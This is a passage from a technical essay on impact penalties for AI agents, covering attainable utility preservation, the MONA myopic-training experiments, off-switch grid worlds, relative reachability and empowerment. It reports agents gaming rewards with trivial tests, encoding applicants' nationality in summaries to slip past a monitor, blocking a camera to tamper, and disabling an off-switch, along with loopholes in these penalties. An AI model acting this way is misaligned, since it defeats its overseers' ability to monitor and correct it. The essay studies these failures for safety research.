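Turner offers one reply to the incentive to wait, as a position to examine rather than a solution. The designers could commit in advance to shutting down any agent that does nothing for a long time and then resumes acting. An agent that is off can attain nothing, so an action likely to get it switched off greatly changes its attainable utility. The robot that idles for fifty steps and then signs the contract would expect to lose everything it could otherwise have achieved, and the long-term penalty would include that loss.

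The mechanism is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on the agent believing the promise, and therefore on people being willing to switch off a useful system because it paused. The bigger weakness is that the agent can keep working while it waits. It can spend fifty steps on small, harmless tasks and then sign. An overseer would see a busy agent do one more thing and would have to know that this particular action had been postponed, which means detecting the impact without help from the penalty.

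One commenter on the post worried that the penalty's strong reaction to the threat of shutdown would keep the agent from doing anything useful, since nearly every action makes people a little more likely to turn it off. With the numbers above and a budget of a single paperclip, an action that raises the chance of shutdown by two percentage points already exceeds the budget when attainable utility is 0.55. Turner also lists this noise as a problem. He later tentatively reported a new form of the long-term penalty that removes the noise and no longer depends on how finely one divides the actions. It is unclear whether the threat of shutdown would still deter a waiting agent under that version, since the deterrent and the noise come from the same term.

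### Shortening the agent's horizon instead

The penalty should reach at least as far as the plan. Designers can meet this condition by lengthening the value horizon, or by shortening the planning horizon until there is little left for a penalty to cover. The second approach has had more experimental attention recently, although the people pursuing it mostly worry about reward hacking, in which an agent collects a high reward through behavior its designers would not want.

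In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train each action only on its immediate reward. To keep the agent useful, that reward includes an overseer's judgment of how much the action will help later. The overseer must judge whether the action looks like a good idea without observing how it turned out. An agent trained this way gains nothing from preparing a trick that pays off three steps later, even if the overseer would never notice it.

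They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. After about 500 training steps, when the problem was to sort a list, the ordinary agent would write the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then submit code that returned its input unchanged. The short-sighted agent scored lower on the training reward but better on separate, high-quality tests.

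In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application and then decided from that summary alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. Without using nationality, the best possible average reward was 0.4. The ordinary agent exceeded this by making its summaries warmer or more doubtful depending on the applicant's nationality, and the monitor did not detect this. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance collapsed. The short-sighted agent scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

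These two tasks have only two steps each, so the third setting is more informative about horizons. An agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees this, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in both and collect two rewards. Farquhar and colleagues varied the planning horizon from one step to the full fifty. With good approval, the one-step agent did what they wanted, and blocking the camera became more common as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but at least one horizon still gave good results without tampering. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent could plan further ahead before it began to do so. They note that in practice nobody will know how many steps the unwanted strategy takes. A designer choosing a waiting period has the same problem.

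The third experiment also included an agent that already tampered with the camera every time. Training it with the short horizon stopped the tampering, so the method can correct this behavior as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the data released with the experiment that the ordinary agent tampered in 91.5% of cases and the short-sighted one in none. Heath then replaced the exact approval, which the original researchers had computed from a perfect policy, with approval learned by a simple classifier. Tampering stayed at zero in the best run, but the agent did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. The training runs were very short, mostly with a single random seed, and an agent that rarely succeeds at anything has little chance to tamper. The results therefore don't show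 whether imperfect approval would still prevent tampering in longer training.

The 2018 proposal uses a hard cut-off instead of discounting, which matters for power because rewards beyond the cut-off have no direct influence. But a shorter horizon is not always safer. The researchers construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent can also accidentally carry out the first part of a long scheme if that part brings immediate reward. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for such schemes. That seems right, but it depends on how often such accidents happen, which the grid world cannot settle.

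The method removes the factory robot's motive for ordering a machine that takes fifty steps to arrive, unless the overseer thinks the order is a good idea. The robot then relies on the overseer's foresight. A theorem in *MONA* shows that if the approval equals the true long-run value of each action, the one-step agent behaves exactly like a perfect long-range planner, so it would order the machine as readily as any other agent. The safety comes from the overseer's refusal to approve plans that people don't understand, which also prevents the agent from discovering good plans of that kind. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation only for future, much stronger systems, and in January 2025 they advised against using the method yet.

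The problem returns when approval is based on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job, and the agent soon learned to slip nationality into the summary for the copy to act on. Combining a short-horizon agent with a long-horizon power penalty may carry a similar risk. The combination is attractive because AUP attaches its penalty to the action itself, so even an agent that looks one step ahead takes the full penalty into account. But attainable utility is a prediction of outcomes under the best possible continuation, and an agent trained against such predictions can learn to influence whatever produces them.

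Shortening the epoch in the 2018 formula would also shorten the wait, because the long-term comparison happens when the epoch ends. With an epoch of ten steps and m still at 100, the penalty for ordering the fifty-step machine falls from 0.45 to 0.09, which is within the budget. The robot no longer has a reason to place the order, but the penalty would do little to prevent an accidental one, and the machine would still be available to the robot five epochs later. A designer who shortens the agent's horizon would do better to keep the waiting period long.

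## The off-switch experiment: one step of inaction against several

Turner and colleagues tested a waiting period in their 2019 grid worlds. In one of them, Correction, the agent can keep its supervisors from switching it off. AUP barely penalizes this if it compares acting with a single step of inaction, but penalizes it heavily if it simulates several idle steps first.

### A switch that the agent can remove

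Correction is a grid with about 19 possible states. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell. Touching the off-switch removes it, and if the agent doesn't do so within its first two time steps, the episode ends. A yellow light comes on one step before shutdown and turns red at shutdown. The agent cannot reach the goal before the deadline, so it can finish its task only by disabling the switch. The best outcome is therefore for the agent to leave the switch intact, even though the task goes unfinished.

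To explain why AUP has trouble here, Turner and colleagues use a single auxiliary function that gives 1 for every step the agent is on and 0 once it is off. If the agent disables the switch now, it can collect 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 250 at γ = 0.996. If it idles for one step, it can still disable the switch on the second, and the paper puts the value of idling at γ/(1−γ), or 249. The raw penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1.

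That arithmetic gives the agent nothing for the idle step, but strictly the agent is still on during that step and should collect its 1, which would make the penalty zero. Either way, the penalty is far below the 250 that the agent would incur if AUP compared it with an agent that is off and can collect nothing. If the idle step earns nothing, the deduction is about 0.003 after scaling and with λ = 0.67, against a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

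Most of the penalty for ordering the machine disappeared in the same way, since the robot could still order it one step later. But with the off-switch, idling on the second step leads to shutdown, so the raw penalty for touching the switch jumps to about 250 on that step. The scaled penalty is even larger because the scale term has shrunk to almost zero. The one-step comparison therefore discourages the robot from avoiding shutdown at the last minute, but not from doing so earlier.

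### Five worlds and seven agents

In the four other worlds, the agent can cause a different kind of trouble:

- In Options, it can push a crate into a corner and never get it out again.
- In Damage, it can bump into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- In Offset, it gets its reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, and can then put the vase back.
- In Interference, it can block a moving pallet that is on its way to somebody.

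The researchers scored each agent with 1 for earning its reward and −2 for causing the trouble, and the agent never observed the −2.

Each trial used a new set of 30 random auxiliary functions. The *model-free* agent, which learns from experience and has no model of its world to simulate with, used the one-step comparison. It trained for 6,000 episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000 and then mostly following the best policy it had found.

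The other AUP agents were planners with perfect models of the grid, and they searched nine steps ahead. They used the attainable utilities the model-free agent had learned, so the value horizon was the same for all the agents. For most of the planners, the waiting period ended at time step 9, so an action on the second step was followed by seven idle steps and an action on the eighth by only one.

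| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with waiting period | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP, one-step comparison | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP penalizing only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
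| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The first two rows differ in planning as well as in the waiting period, but the third row suggests that planning alone doesn't help. The agent in that row also plans nine steps ahead, and it compares its abilities with those it had at the start, when it was on and could still disable the switch. Disabling the switch preserves those abilities.

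The agent that penalizes only decreases waits as long as the successful one but still disables the switch, because escaping shutdown is a gain. In separate tests, *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* also found that versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that penalized only decreases disabled the off-switch, while versions that penalized any difference did not.

The fourth agent passes Correction because an agent that never acted would be switched off after two steps. In Offset, however, it puts the rescued vase back on the belt because the inaction baseline gives it an incentive to do so.

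The model-free agent leaves the switch alone when λ is above 1, but only because it then has no incentive to finish the episode.

The successful agent's result also depends on λ. With the waiting period, disabling the switch adds a scaled penalty of about 1, if the scale term is the one in the published formula, and finishing the episode adds another 1. At λ = 0.67 the two deductions total 1.34, more than the reward for reaching the goal, so the agent stays where it is. Below about λ = 0.5 it would disable the switch.

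Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could start with a large λ and lower it until the agent does something effective. In Correction, the agent can only be effective by disabling the switch, so this procedure would end with a disabled switch under either comparison, at λ = 1 or at about half that.

### What the discount factor could and could not repair

The researchers also varied γ, λ and the number of auxiliary functions for the model-free agent. They found that low values of γ penalized mere movement, and that a γ of about 0.996 worked best in Options. Performance fell as γ came closer to 1 because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values. The upper limit on γ in this experiment therefore came from the amount of experience needed for learning, and is little evidence of how far ahead a good penalty should look.

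A long value horizon helps in Options, as in the credit-card example, because the crate, like the card under the fridge, is permanently out of reach one step later. In Correction the loss of control is also permanent, but the one-step comparison measures it as a small delay, so its penalty shrinks as γ rises. With the auxiliary function for staying on, the scaled penalty for disabling the switch is (1−γ)/γ.

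| γ | Effective horizon | Scaled penalty for disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.67 | 3 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.010 |
| 0.996 | 250 | 0.004 |

The setting that worked best for the crate is thus nearly the worst for the switch. At λ = 0.67, reaching the goal is still worth 0.33 after the penalty for finishing. To outweigh that, the scaled penalty for disabling the switch would have to be at least 0.49, so γ would have to be about 0.67 or lower (ignoring the discount on the agent's own reward). That gives an effective horizon of about three steps, at which the agent would hardly move. Tuning λ automatically, as Overman and Bayati do, would not help either if the two things being compared receive nearly the same score, because no reasonable λ would make a difference of 0.004 large.

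All the agents in these experiments used the same γ for their own task and for the auxiliary values, though there is no strong reason to. In his thesis, Turner derives a penalty similar to AUP from a game in which the designer reveals the real objective only after a delay. He reports being surprised that the resulting problem has a strictly smaller discount factor than the original. A possible explanation is that the agent has to hedge only until it learns what the designer wants, so each further step of hedging counts only if the agent is still waiting. This argument concerns how long the agent stays uncertain, so it doesn't settle how long to wait before comparing abilities.

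### How long is long enough?

Turner and colleagues reported that their results did not depend on the length of the simulation, as long as it allowed for the relevant interaction with the environment. In Correction, the simulation has to cover two steps. Turner later described the same remedy with five steps instead of nine, which works just as well.

Someone who built the grid and knows when the switch triggers can easily meet this condition. Outside a grid, the relevant interaction might be an audit next quarter, or a supervisor who returns from leave and notices that the alerts have stopped. Nobody can list all such events in advance, and a designer who could would have little need for a general penalty. The larger experiments that followed don't help with this. Turner ran them without a model or any simulated waiting, so they didn't use the feature that solved Correction.

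The obvious response is to simulate inaction for far longer than seems necessary. This takes more computing time, but a worse problem is that the simulated agent takes one action and can then do nothing else. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that such an agent can jump but cannot plan its landing. The simulation would therefore show every jump ending in a fall.

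Suppose the factory robot must open a valve for ten steps to fill a tank. Under the one-step comparison, opening the valve counts as harmless because the robot could still close it later. With a fifty-step wait, the simulated robot opens the valve and then does nothing for fifty steps, which floods the factory. If the flood would destroy everything the auxiliary functions measure, opening the valve incurs a scaled penalty of about 1.

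Once the valve is open, the flood is part of the baseline. Closing the valve then makes the future very different from the one in which the robot does nothing, so the robot incurs a second penalty of about the same size. A robot with no other reason to close the valve would leave it open. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes a milder version, in which an agent has to open a door and the open door will later cause a vase to break. The agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and after that the stepwise comparison gives it no incentive to prevent the damage.

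Similarly, an agent that had disabled the off-switch for a good reason would incur a large penalty for restoring it, since a working switch would soon lead to shutdown.

A comparison with never having acted would remove this problem but bring back the one with the vase on the conveyor belt. Designers can reduce the conflict by changing the task reward. If the agent gets its reward only while the vase stays rescued, it has a reason not to put the vase back, and the stricter baseline becomes usable. This requires designers to know which effects belong to the task. They usually do, but they may not be able to express that knowledge as a reward.

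*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* proposes another remedy, which is to simulate the agent's current policy after the action instead of inaction. The simulated robot then closes its valve, and the first penalty disappears. But the comparison would still be with an idle robot, so each step of a long project would incur a penalty for the whole project. For the home-built machine at γ = 0.99 with a fifty-step wait, the raw penalties would total about 980, roughly 28 times the robot's gain. Doing nothing would no longer always avoid a penalty, because an agent that idles now and plans to disable the switch on the next step would incur the penalty twice.

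Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* protects the off-switch with its own utility function instead of relying on the penalty. The design has five utility functions in a strict order of priority, including one for deference to people, one for keeping the off-switch accessible, and a version of AUP adapted to an agent's beliefs. Designers therefore no longer have to choose a waiting period to protect the switch, but they would still have to choose one for money, machines or any other source of power without its own utility function.

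### Dividing by the cost of inaction

In 2020 Turner returned to the weakness that Correction had shown. He noted that if the designers are going to shut the agent down in five minutes, the one-step comparison gives it about zero penalty for preventing the shutdown. One option was for AUP to compare what the agent can attain after acting and then waiting a week with what it can attain after only waiting a week. With staying on as the only auxiliary function, this seemed to him to penalize the power gained in all the classic catastrophe scenarios.

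A one-week horizon works well for a shutdown five minutes away. If a step takes an hour, a week is also long enough for the fifty-step machine to arrive. But ordering a machine that takes 500 hours would still incur only a small penalty, as ordering the fifty-step machine did under a shorter horizon.

Turner saw a different loophole. An agent might become far more able to reach its own goal without becoming any better at staying on. The factory machine is a simple case, since it makes the robot ten times as productive and no harder to switch off. He therefore replaced the auxiliary functions with the agent's own reward function, reasoning that an agent gains power in order to get more of that reward. He left the immediate reward out of the comparison and stopped penalizing losses. Finally, he changed the scale term:

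Penalty(s, a) = max(V(after a) − V(after ∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

V is now the attainable utility for the agent's own goal, and "after" refers to the state one step later. The numerator is what the agent gains by acting instead of idling. The denominator is what an agent that otherwise acts as well as possible loses by idling for one step, and if that loss is zero, the agent does nothing.

For the fifty-step machine, let the robot's own reward be the earlier auxiliary reward, 0.1 per step without the machine and 1 with it. If the robot orders now, the machine will be 49 steps away on the next step, instead of 50 if it idles. The numerator is therefore V(49) − V(50) = 0.9γ⁴⁹. The denominator is the value lost by receiving the machine one step later, 0.9γ⁵⁰, so the ratio is 1/γ.

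| γ | Old scaled penalty for ordering | Revised penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0045 | 1.11 |
| 0.96 | 0.022 | 1.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.0085 | 1.01 |
| 0.996 | 0.0035 | 1.004 |

The ratio now barely depends on the value horizon or the delivery time. A machine that takes 500 steps to deliver gives the same ratio, and the penalty no longer shrinks when power arrives late.

Unfortunately, the ratio also no longer depends on the size of the gain. If the machine made the robot only 1% more productive, the ratio would still be 1/γ. If the robot's goal were to hold the credit card from the first example, the ratio for picking it up would also be 1/γ. One commenter on the proposal showed that this holds at every step of the agent's best plan, whatever the task, and concluded that the formula resembles a measure of power less than it resembles a rule for settling for less than the best. That seems right,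 because the formula penalizes the share of the best available improvement that an action captures.

The one reported test fits this reading. In Correction, the revised agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, compared with 1 for the model-free version. Turner explains that the penalty comes from following the best route before reaching the goal, so the lower limit is less of an improvement than it looks. Each step incurs a penalty of about λ and the goal is worth 1, so a route with about eight penalized steps would give a limit of about 0.125. The same agent would probably refuse to walk the same route in a grid without a switch.

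For the same reason, the robot that builds its machine incurs this penalty fifty times, while the robot that orders one incurs it once. At γ = 0.99, having the machine on order is worth 54 more to the robot than never getting one, so a single deduction of 0.68, the amount at λ = 0.67, will not deter it from ordering.

The robot can even avoid that deduction. Suppose a second supplier sells the same machine with delivery in 51 steps instead of 50. One step after ordering from it, the robot is 50 steps from having the machine, exactly like a robot that idled and can still use the faster supplier. It has gained nothing over idling, so the penalty is zero. Choosing the slower supplier lowers the robot's attainable utility by 0.54, which is less than the 0.68 deduction it avoids. The robot would therefore choose the slower supplier and get the same power one step later.

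Because the scale term depends on the best available option, it can also reduce the penalty for other gains. If the first supplier takes orders only today, the robot loses 54.5 by idling. If it instead takes a smaller opportunity that improves on idling by, say, 0.54, the penalty is about 0.01. On an ordinary day, the same gain might incur a penalty of 1. Another commenter on the proposal worried that an agent could deliberately create such situations.

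Dropping the auxiliary functions creates a problem that doesn't depend on time. An objector in the same discussion imagined an AI whose task is to design viruses in a lab. The AI would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, because that makes it better at its task, but not for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, because that doesn't help with the task.

Turner defended the underlying idea with the example of a factory owner who tells a manager to make a lot of paperclips this month and threatens to fire the manager for upgrading the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and deal with problems. His critic asked whether repairing a broken machine or making people work longer hours would count as an upgrade, and argued that the instruction is clear only because it names what is forbidden. Without such a list, only the reward available right now separates pursuing a goal over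 time from becoming more able to pursue it, so an agent that took the rule literally would be too short-sighted to be useful. Turner accepted that his equations did not work as well as he had hoped, but he still thought the idea had some merit.

A more general objection, which Turner left open, is that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can change what counts as its attainable utility and so undermine the comparison with inaction.

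## Relative reachability with and without discounting

An auxiliary value in AUP needs either a discount factor below 1 or a cut-off, because a steady reward collected forever adds up to infinity. Relative reachability doesn't have this problem, so designers can remove its value horizon. The resulting penalty depends only on whether states can still be reached, however long that takes.

### Counting the steps back

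Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γ_r^N]

N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, the maximum is over all policies, and γ_r is a discount factor used only in this measure. The agent's current state has a reachability of 1, and a state it can never reach has 0. At γ_r = 0.99, a state ten steps away has 0.90. As γ_r approaches 1, the number of steps matters less, and R provably approaches the highest probability of ever reaching y. Krakovna told AXRP (2021) that undiscounted reachability is in effect a yes-or-no value, which is exactly true in a deterministic environment.

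Relative reachability compares the agent's current state s with a baseline state s′ and averages the losses over all |S| states of the world:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The result always lies between 0 and 1, so it needs no scale term.

Suppose a robot drops a credit card down a stairwell, and the only two states are the card upstairs and the card downstairs. Dropping the card takes one step and fetching it takes n steps. If the robot had done nothing, the card would still be upstairs, so dropping it lowers the reachability of that state from 1 to γ_r^n. The downstairs state becomes easier to reach, but the formula doesn't count increases. The penalty, averaged over the two states, is therefore (1 − γ_r^n)/2.

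| Steps to fetch the card | γ_r = 0.9 | γ_r = 0.99 | γ_r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.497 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.497 | 0 |
| Never | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without discounting, relative reachability penalizes only permanent loss, however long the detour. With discounting, it also penalizes delay, but beyond the effective horizon a slow repair gets almost the same penalty as no repair. At γ_r = 0.9, a fifty-step errand is penalized almost as much as losing the card for good. A designer who can wait fifty steps for the card but not five hundred would want something close to the middle column.

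Discounting also reduces the weight of distant possibilities. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues with two vases and four states, breaking one vase gives a penalty of (1 + γ_r)/4. The lost state in which both vases are whole contributes 1 to the sum, because the agent was in it, and the lost state in which only the other vase is broken contributes γ_r, because it was one step away. In general, a state that was k steps away and becomes unreachable adds γ_r^k to the sum.

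If the robot burns the only blueprints for a machine that would have taken fifty steps to build, the loss of the machine counts as 0.005 at γ_r = 0.9, 0.61 at γ_r = 0.99, and 1 without discounting. Without discounting, the penalty ignores how long repairs take, but it also gives full weight to the loss of things that nobody has had time to do yet, which is an advantage if the penalty is meant to protect people's long-term options.

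### Power that the robot could hand back

The formula above counts only losses. Krakovna and colleagues call this truncation, and they also test a version that replaces max(…, 0) with the absolute difference, so that gains count too. This choice is independent of the discount factor. A penalty that ignores gains misses some kinds of power at any horizon, and an undiscounted penalty misses others even when it counts gains.

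The two states are now "the robot has the machine" and "the robot does not have it". Getting the machine takes fifty steps and handing it back takes ten. The robot has the machine, and the penalty compares its state with that of a robot that never acted.

| Situation | Losses only, γ_r = 1 | Gains and losses, γ_r = 1 | Losses only, γ_r = 0.99 | Gains and losses, γ_r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
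| Robot could return it; idle robot could still get one | 0 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.25 |
| Robot could return it; idle robot has missed its chance | 0 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.55 |
| Robot could not return it; idle robot could still get one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

In the first row, a fifty-step lead has no effect on the undiscounted measure. The robot could give up the machine, and an idle robot could catch up, so both can reach every state. Most power that matters in practice belongs in this row. An agent can spend a bank balance or close a user account, and an agent that lacks them today could usually acquire them later. But a fifty-step lead may be enough to win a contest with a supervisor, and a robot that could return the machine may not intend to.

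The robot's ability to return the machine doesn't help the supervisor, since reachability describes only what the agent can do. If the robot changes the lock on the workshop and keeps the key, it can still reach every state, including the one in which it has handed over the key. The undiscounted penalty is zero even though the supervisor can no longer get in.

Naiff and Goel argue that reachability penalties allow an agent to gain power, and that enough power makes the penalty ineffective, because a powerful agent can do impactful things while keeping its ability to reach its goals. In the stairwell example, suppose the card falls behind a wall that the robot cannot open, for a penalty of 0.5. If the robot first gets a machine that opens walls, it can retrieve the card, so without discounting there is no penalty for dropping it. There is also no penalty for getting the machine if the robot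 can hand it back. With γ_r = 0.99 and fifty steps of demolition, dropping the card would still incur a penalty of 0.20. Discounting therefore somewhat limits how much an agent can reduce the penalty for damage by being able to repair it.

The measure also leaves out every drawback of repair except the time it takes. Krakovna and colleagues note that a state one step away counts as nearly fully reachable even if that step would bring a large negative reward. They suggest adding a term for such losses and giving more weight to states that people value more.

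Work on undoing actions has since moved from grid worlds to software agents. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) grades their actions in five classes by how recoverable they are, and cites relative reachability as a precedent. In its file tests, restoring the version from before an agent's edit erased whatever a colleague had written after the edit.

### Damage that comes later

A one-step comparison misses the fall of a vase that the agent has put on a conveyor belt, and waiting several idle steps before comparing catches it only if the vase has fallen by then. Krakovna and colleagues object that a single comparison, however late, misses everything after it. They replace it with a sum over all later moments. For a future in which the agent idles from state s onward, let s_k be the state after k idle steps. The *rollout value* for reaching state y is

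RV(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^k R(s_k; y), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The weights (1 − γ)γ^k add up to 1, so this is an average of the agent's abilities over the whole idle future. The penalty then compares the rollout value after the action with the rollout value after a no-op. In a deterministic world, the agent does not have to simulate the whole future each time, because the sum obeys a recursion:

RV(s) = (1 − γ)R(s; y) + γRV(s₁)

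The agent combines its ability now with the rollout value one idle step later, which it already has from earlier updates.

This removes the arbitrary stopping point, but a horizon remains because the sum is discounted. The discount factor is γ, from the agent's own task, not γ_r. If the agent causes a permanent loss that appears after D idle steps, the loss is weighted by γ^D.

| Idle steps before the loss | One comparison after 9 steps | Sum, γ = 0.9 | Sum, γ = 0.99 |
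|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 0 | about 0 | 0.007 |

Setting γ_r to 1 changes nothing in this table. "Undiscounted" relative reachability ignores the time it takes to undo an effect, but with the rollout sum it still discounts the time the effect takes to appear. If the loss appears after D steps and the agent needs n steps to reverse it, its weight is γ^D(1 − γ_r^n). A leak that starts in 500 steps therefore gets almost no weight at γ = 0.99, even if the loss is permanent and γ_r = 1.

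Krakovna and colleagues apply the same sum to attainable utility, so we can try it on the machine that arrives fifty steps after the robot orders it. At γ = 0.99, ordering the machine eventually raises attainable utility by 35.5, and the sum gives a raw penalty of 27.5 if gains count. A single comparison after ten steps gave 5.8. For the machine that takes 500 steps to arrive, the sum gives 3.0, which is better than the 0.39 from a fifty-step wait but still only about 3% of the eventual gain of 89.

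Averaging reachability over time before comparing can let a temporary gain cancel a permanent loss, which a single comparison does not. Suppose a tool lies 69 steps away, so that its reachability is 0.5 at γ_r = 0.99. The robot arranges for somebody to put the tool in its hand for 69 steps and then destroy it. With γ = 0.99, the average reachability over that future is 1 − 0.99⁶⁹, which is also 0.5, so the penalty is zero. Subtracting at each moment and only then averaging would give 0.25. Undiscounted reachability avoids the cancellation here because a tool the robot can certainly reach already has the maximum value of 1, so having it in hand cannot raise that value.

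### Where discounting changed the result

Krakovna and colleagues compared γ_r = 0.99 with γ_r = 1 in small grid worlds, using agents that learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds. Each penalty used one of three baselines: the starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, or the stepwise inaction baseline with the rollout sum. They also tested a cruder *unreachability* measure, 1 − R(s; s′), which penalizes difficulty in reaching the baseline state. They tested attainable utility only with discounting because the undiscounted version did not converge reliably.

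The researchers tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 for every combination and kept the weight that scored best on a performance measure the agent never saw. A real designer would not have that measure, so a pass means that at least one of the weights worked, and a failure means that none did. These are the results for relative reachability.

| World and baseline | Losses only, γ_r = 0.99 | Losses only, γ_r = 1 | Gains and losses, γ_r = 0.99 | Gains and losses, γ_r = 1 |
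|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, starting state | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Sushi, never acted or stepwise | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Box, all three baselines | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Off-switch, starting state | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Off-switch, never acted | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Vase, starting state or stepwise | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Vase, never acted | fail | **pass** | fail | fail |

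In Sushi, a dish travels along a conveyor belt toward a person who will eat it. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt, and the designers want it to leave the dish alone. If the baseline is the starting state, relative reachability counts the eaten sushi as a loss, so the agent knocks the dish off the belt before the person can eat it. Discounting makes little difference because eating the sushi is irreversible.

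Box poses the same problem as the crate in Options. The shortest route pushes a box into a corner for good, and a slightly longer one pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. With the relative reachability penalty, the agent took the longer route at both values of γ_r, because pushing the box into the corner makes more states permanently unreachable. The unreachability measure failed with every baseline. After pushing the box either way, the agent is on the other side of it and cannot restore the original arrangement. Both routes therefore get the maximum penalty of 1, and the agent takes the shorter one.

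The off-switch world is the one Turner and colleagues call Correction. Under the never-acted baseline, penalties on losses alone failed there with and without discounting, because escaping shutdown is a gain. Krakovna and colleagues have no results there for the stepwise baseline because their recursion assumes a deterministic world, and this one is random. Under the starting-state baseline, Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the switch, but Krakovna and colleagues' agent left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this is because disabling the switch is irreversible. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* mentions the discrepancy as the one exception to otherwise similar results. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that the benefit of counting gains did not carry over to another test world, in which interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

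Discounting decided the outcome only in Vase. As in Offset, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a belt. The reward is 50 and the episode lasts 20 steps. If the agent had never acted, the vase would be broken. After the rescue, the agent can still put the vase back and let it break, so without discounting it has lost no reachability. With discounting, the agent incurs a small penalty on every step until the vase is broken, because the states with a broken vase are a few steps further away than if it had never acted. It therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

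If breaking the vase takes five steps, the penalty is small, since the reachability of the broken-vase states falls by only about 5% at γ_r = 0.99. But the agent already has its reward, so it has no reason to accept even a small penalty, and no penalty weight between 0.1 and 300 stopped it from breaking the vase. Penalizing gains in reachability produces the same result without discounting, because rescuing the vase makes new states reachable and the agent can remove that difference only by breaking the vase.

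Krakovna and colleagues concluded that a measure that penalizes reversible changes needs the stepwise baseline. They recommended either that baseline, with relative reachability or attainable utility, or the never-acted baseline with undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses. The second combination does not penalize the robot's fifty-step lead. Because it ignores all reversible changes, it passes the Vase test but also overlooks a lead that the robot could give up.

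Krakovna later preferred the never-acted baseline, and on AXRP she blamed the Vase result partly on the task reward. An earlier version of the world had let the agent collect the reward repeatedly by taking the vase on and off the belt. If the designers instead gave a reward of 50 for each step on which the vase is intact, the reward would easily outweigh a discounted penalty of this size, even at a weight of 300, and they could keep both the never-acted baseline and the discount.

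*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives a reason to discount. It treats 1 − γ as the chance, at each step, that the current task ends and an unknown new one begins in the same world. The agent is rewarded for how quickly it could complete that next task. Breaking a vase that takes fifty steps to repair therefore reduces this reward, because the next task may need the vase sooner. In deterministic worlds, this gives the agent the same incentives as discounted relative reachability.

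It also ignores gains in the same way. To keep the agent from interfering with things like the diner's sushi, the method adds a hypothetical second agent that has done nothing so far and sends both toward the next goal. The first to arrive earns no credit until the other arrives. A robot that already has the machine is therefore neither rewarded nor penalized for its fifty-step lead.

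## Empowerment over one step, five steps and a hundred

Empowerment also depends on the states an agent can reach, but only on how many there are. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a general measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. The value horizon is usually a fixed number of steps, and changing it by one step can make the penalty for a large gain in power appear or vanish.

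### Control measured in bits

The definition comes from the theory of communication. Suppose an observer looks at the world after n steps and tries to work out what the agent did. If different actions led to visibly different results, the observer can learn a lot, and the agent had a lot of control. If the world looks the same whatever the agent did, it had none. Mutual information puts a number on this:

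I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is the sequence of the agent's next n actions, and S is the state that follows. The entropy H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about S, measured in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the actions. The difference between them is the mutual information I(S; A). The n-step empowerment of a state is the largest I(S; A) the agent could produce by choosing the probabilities of its action sequences. Like attainable utility, it describes what the agent could do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that even an agent that seeks empowerment does not act according to those probabilities.

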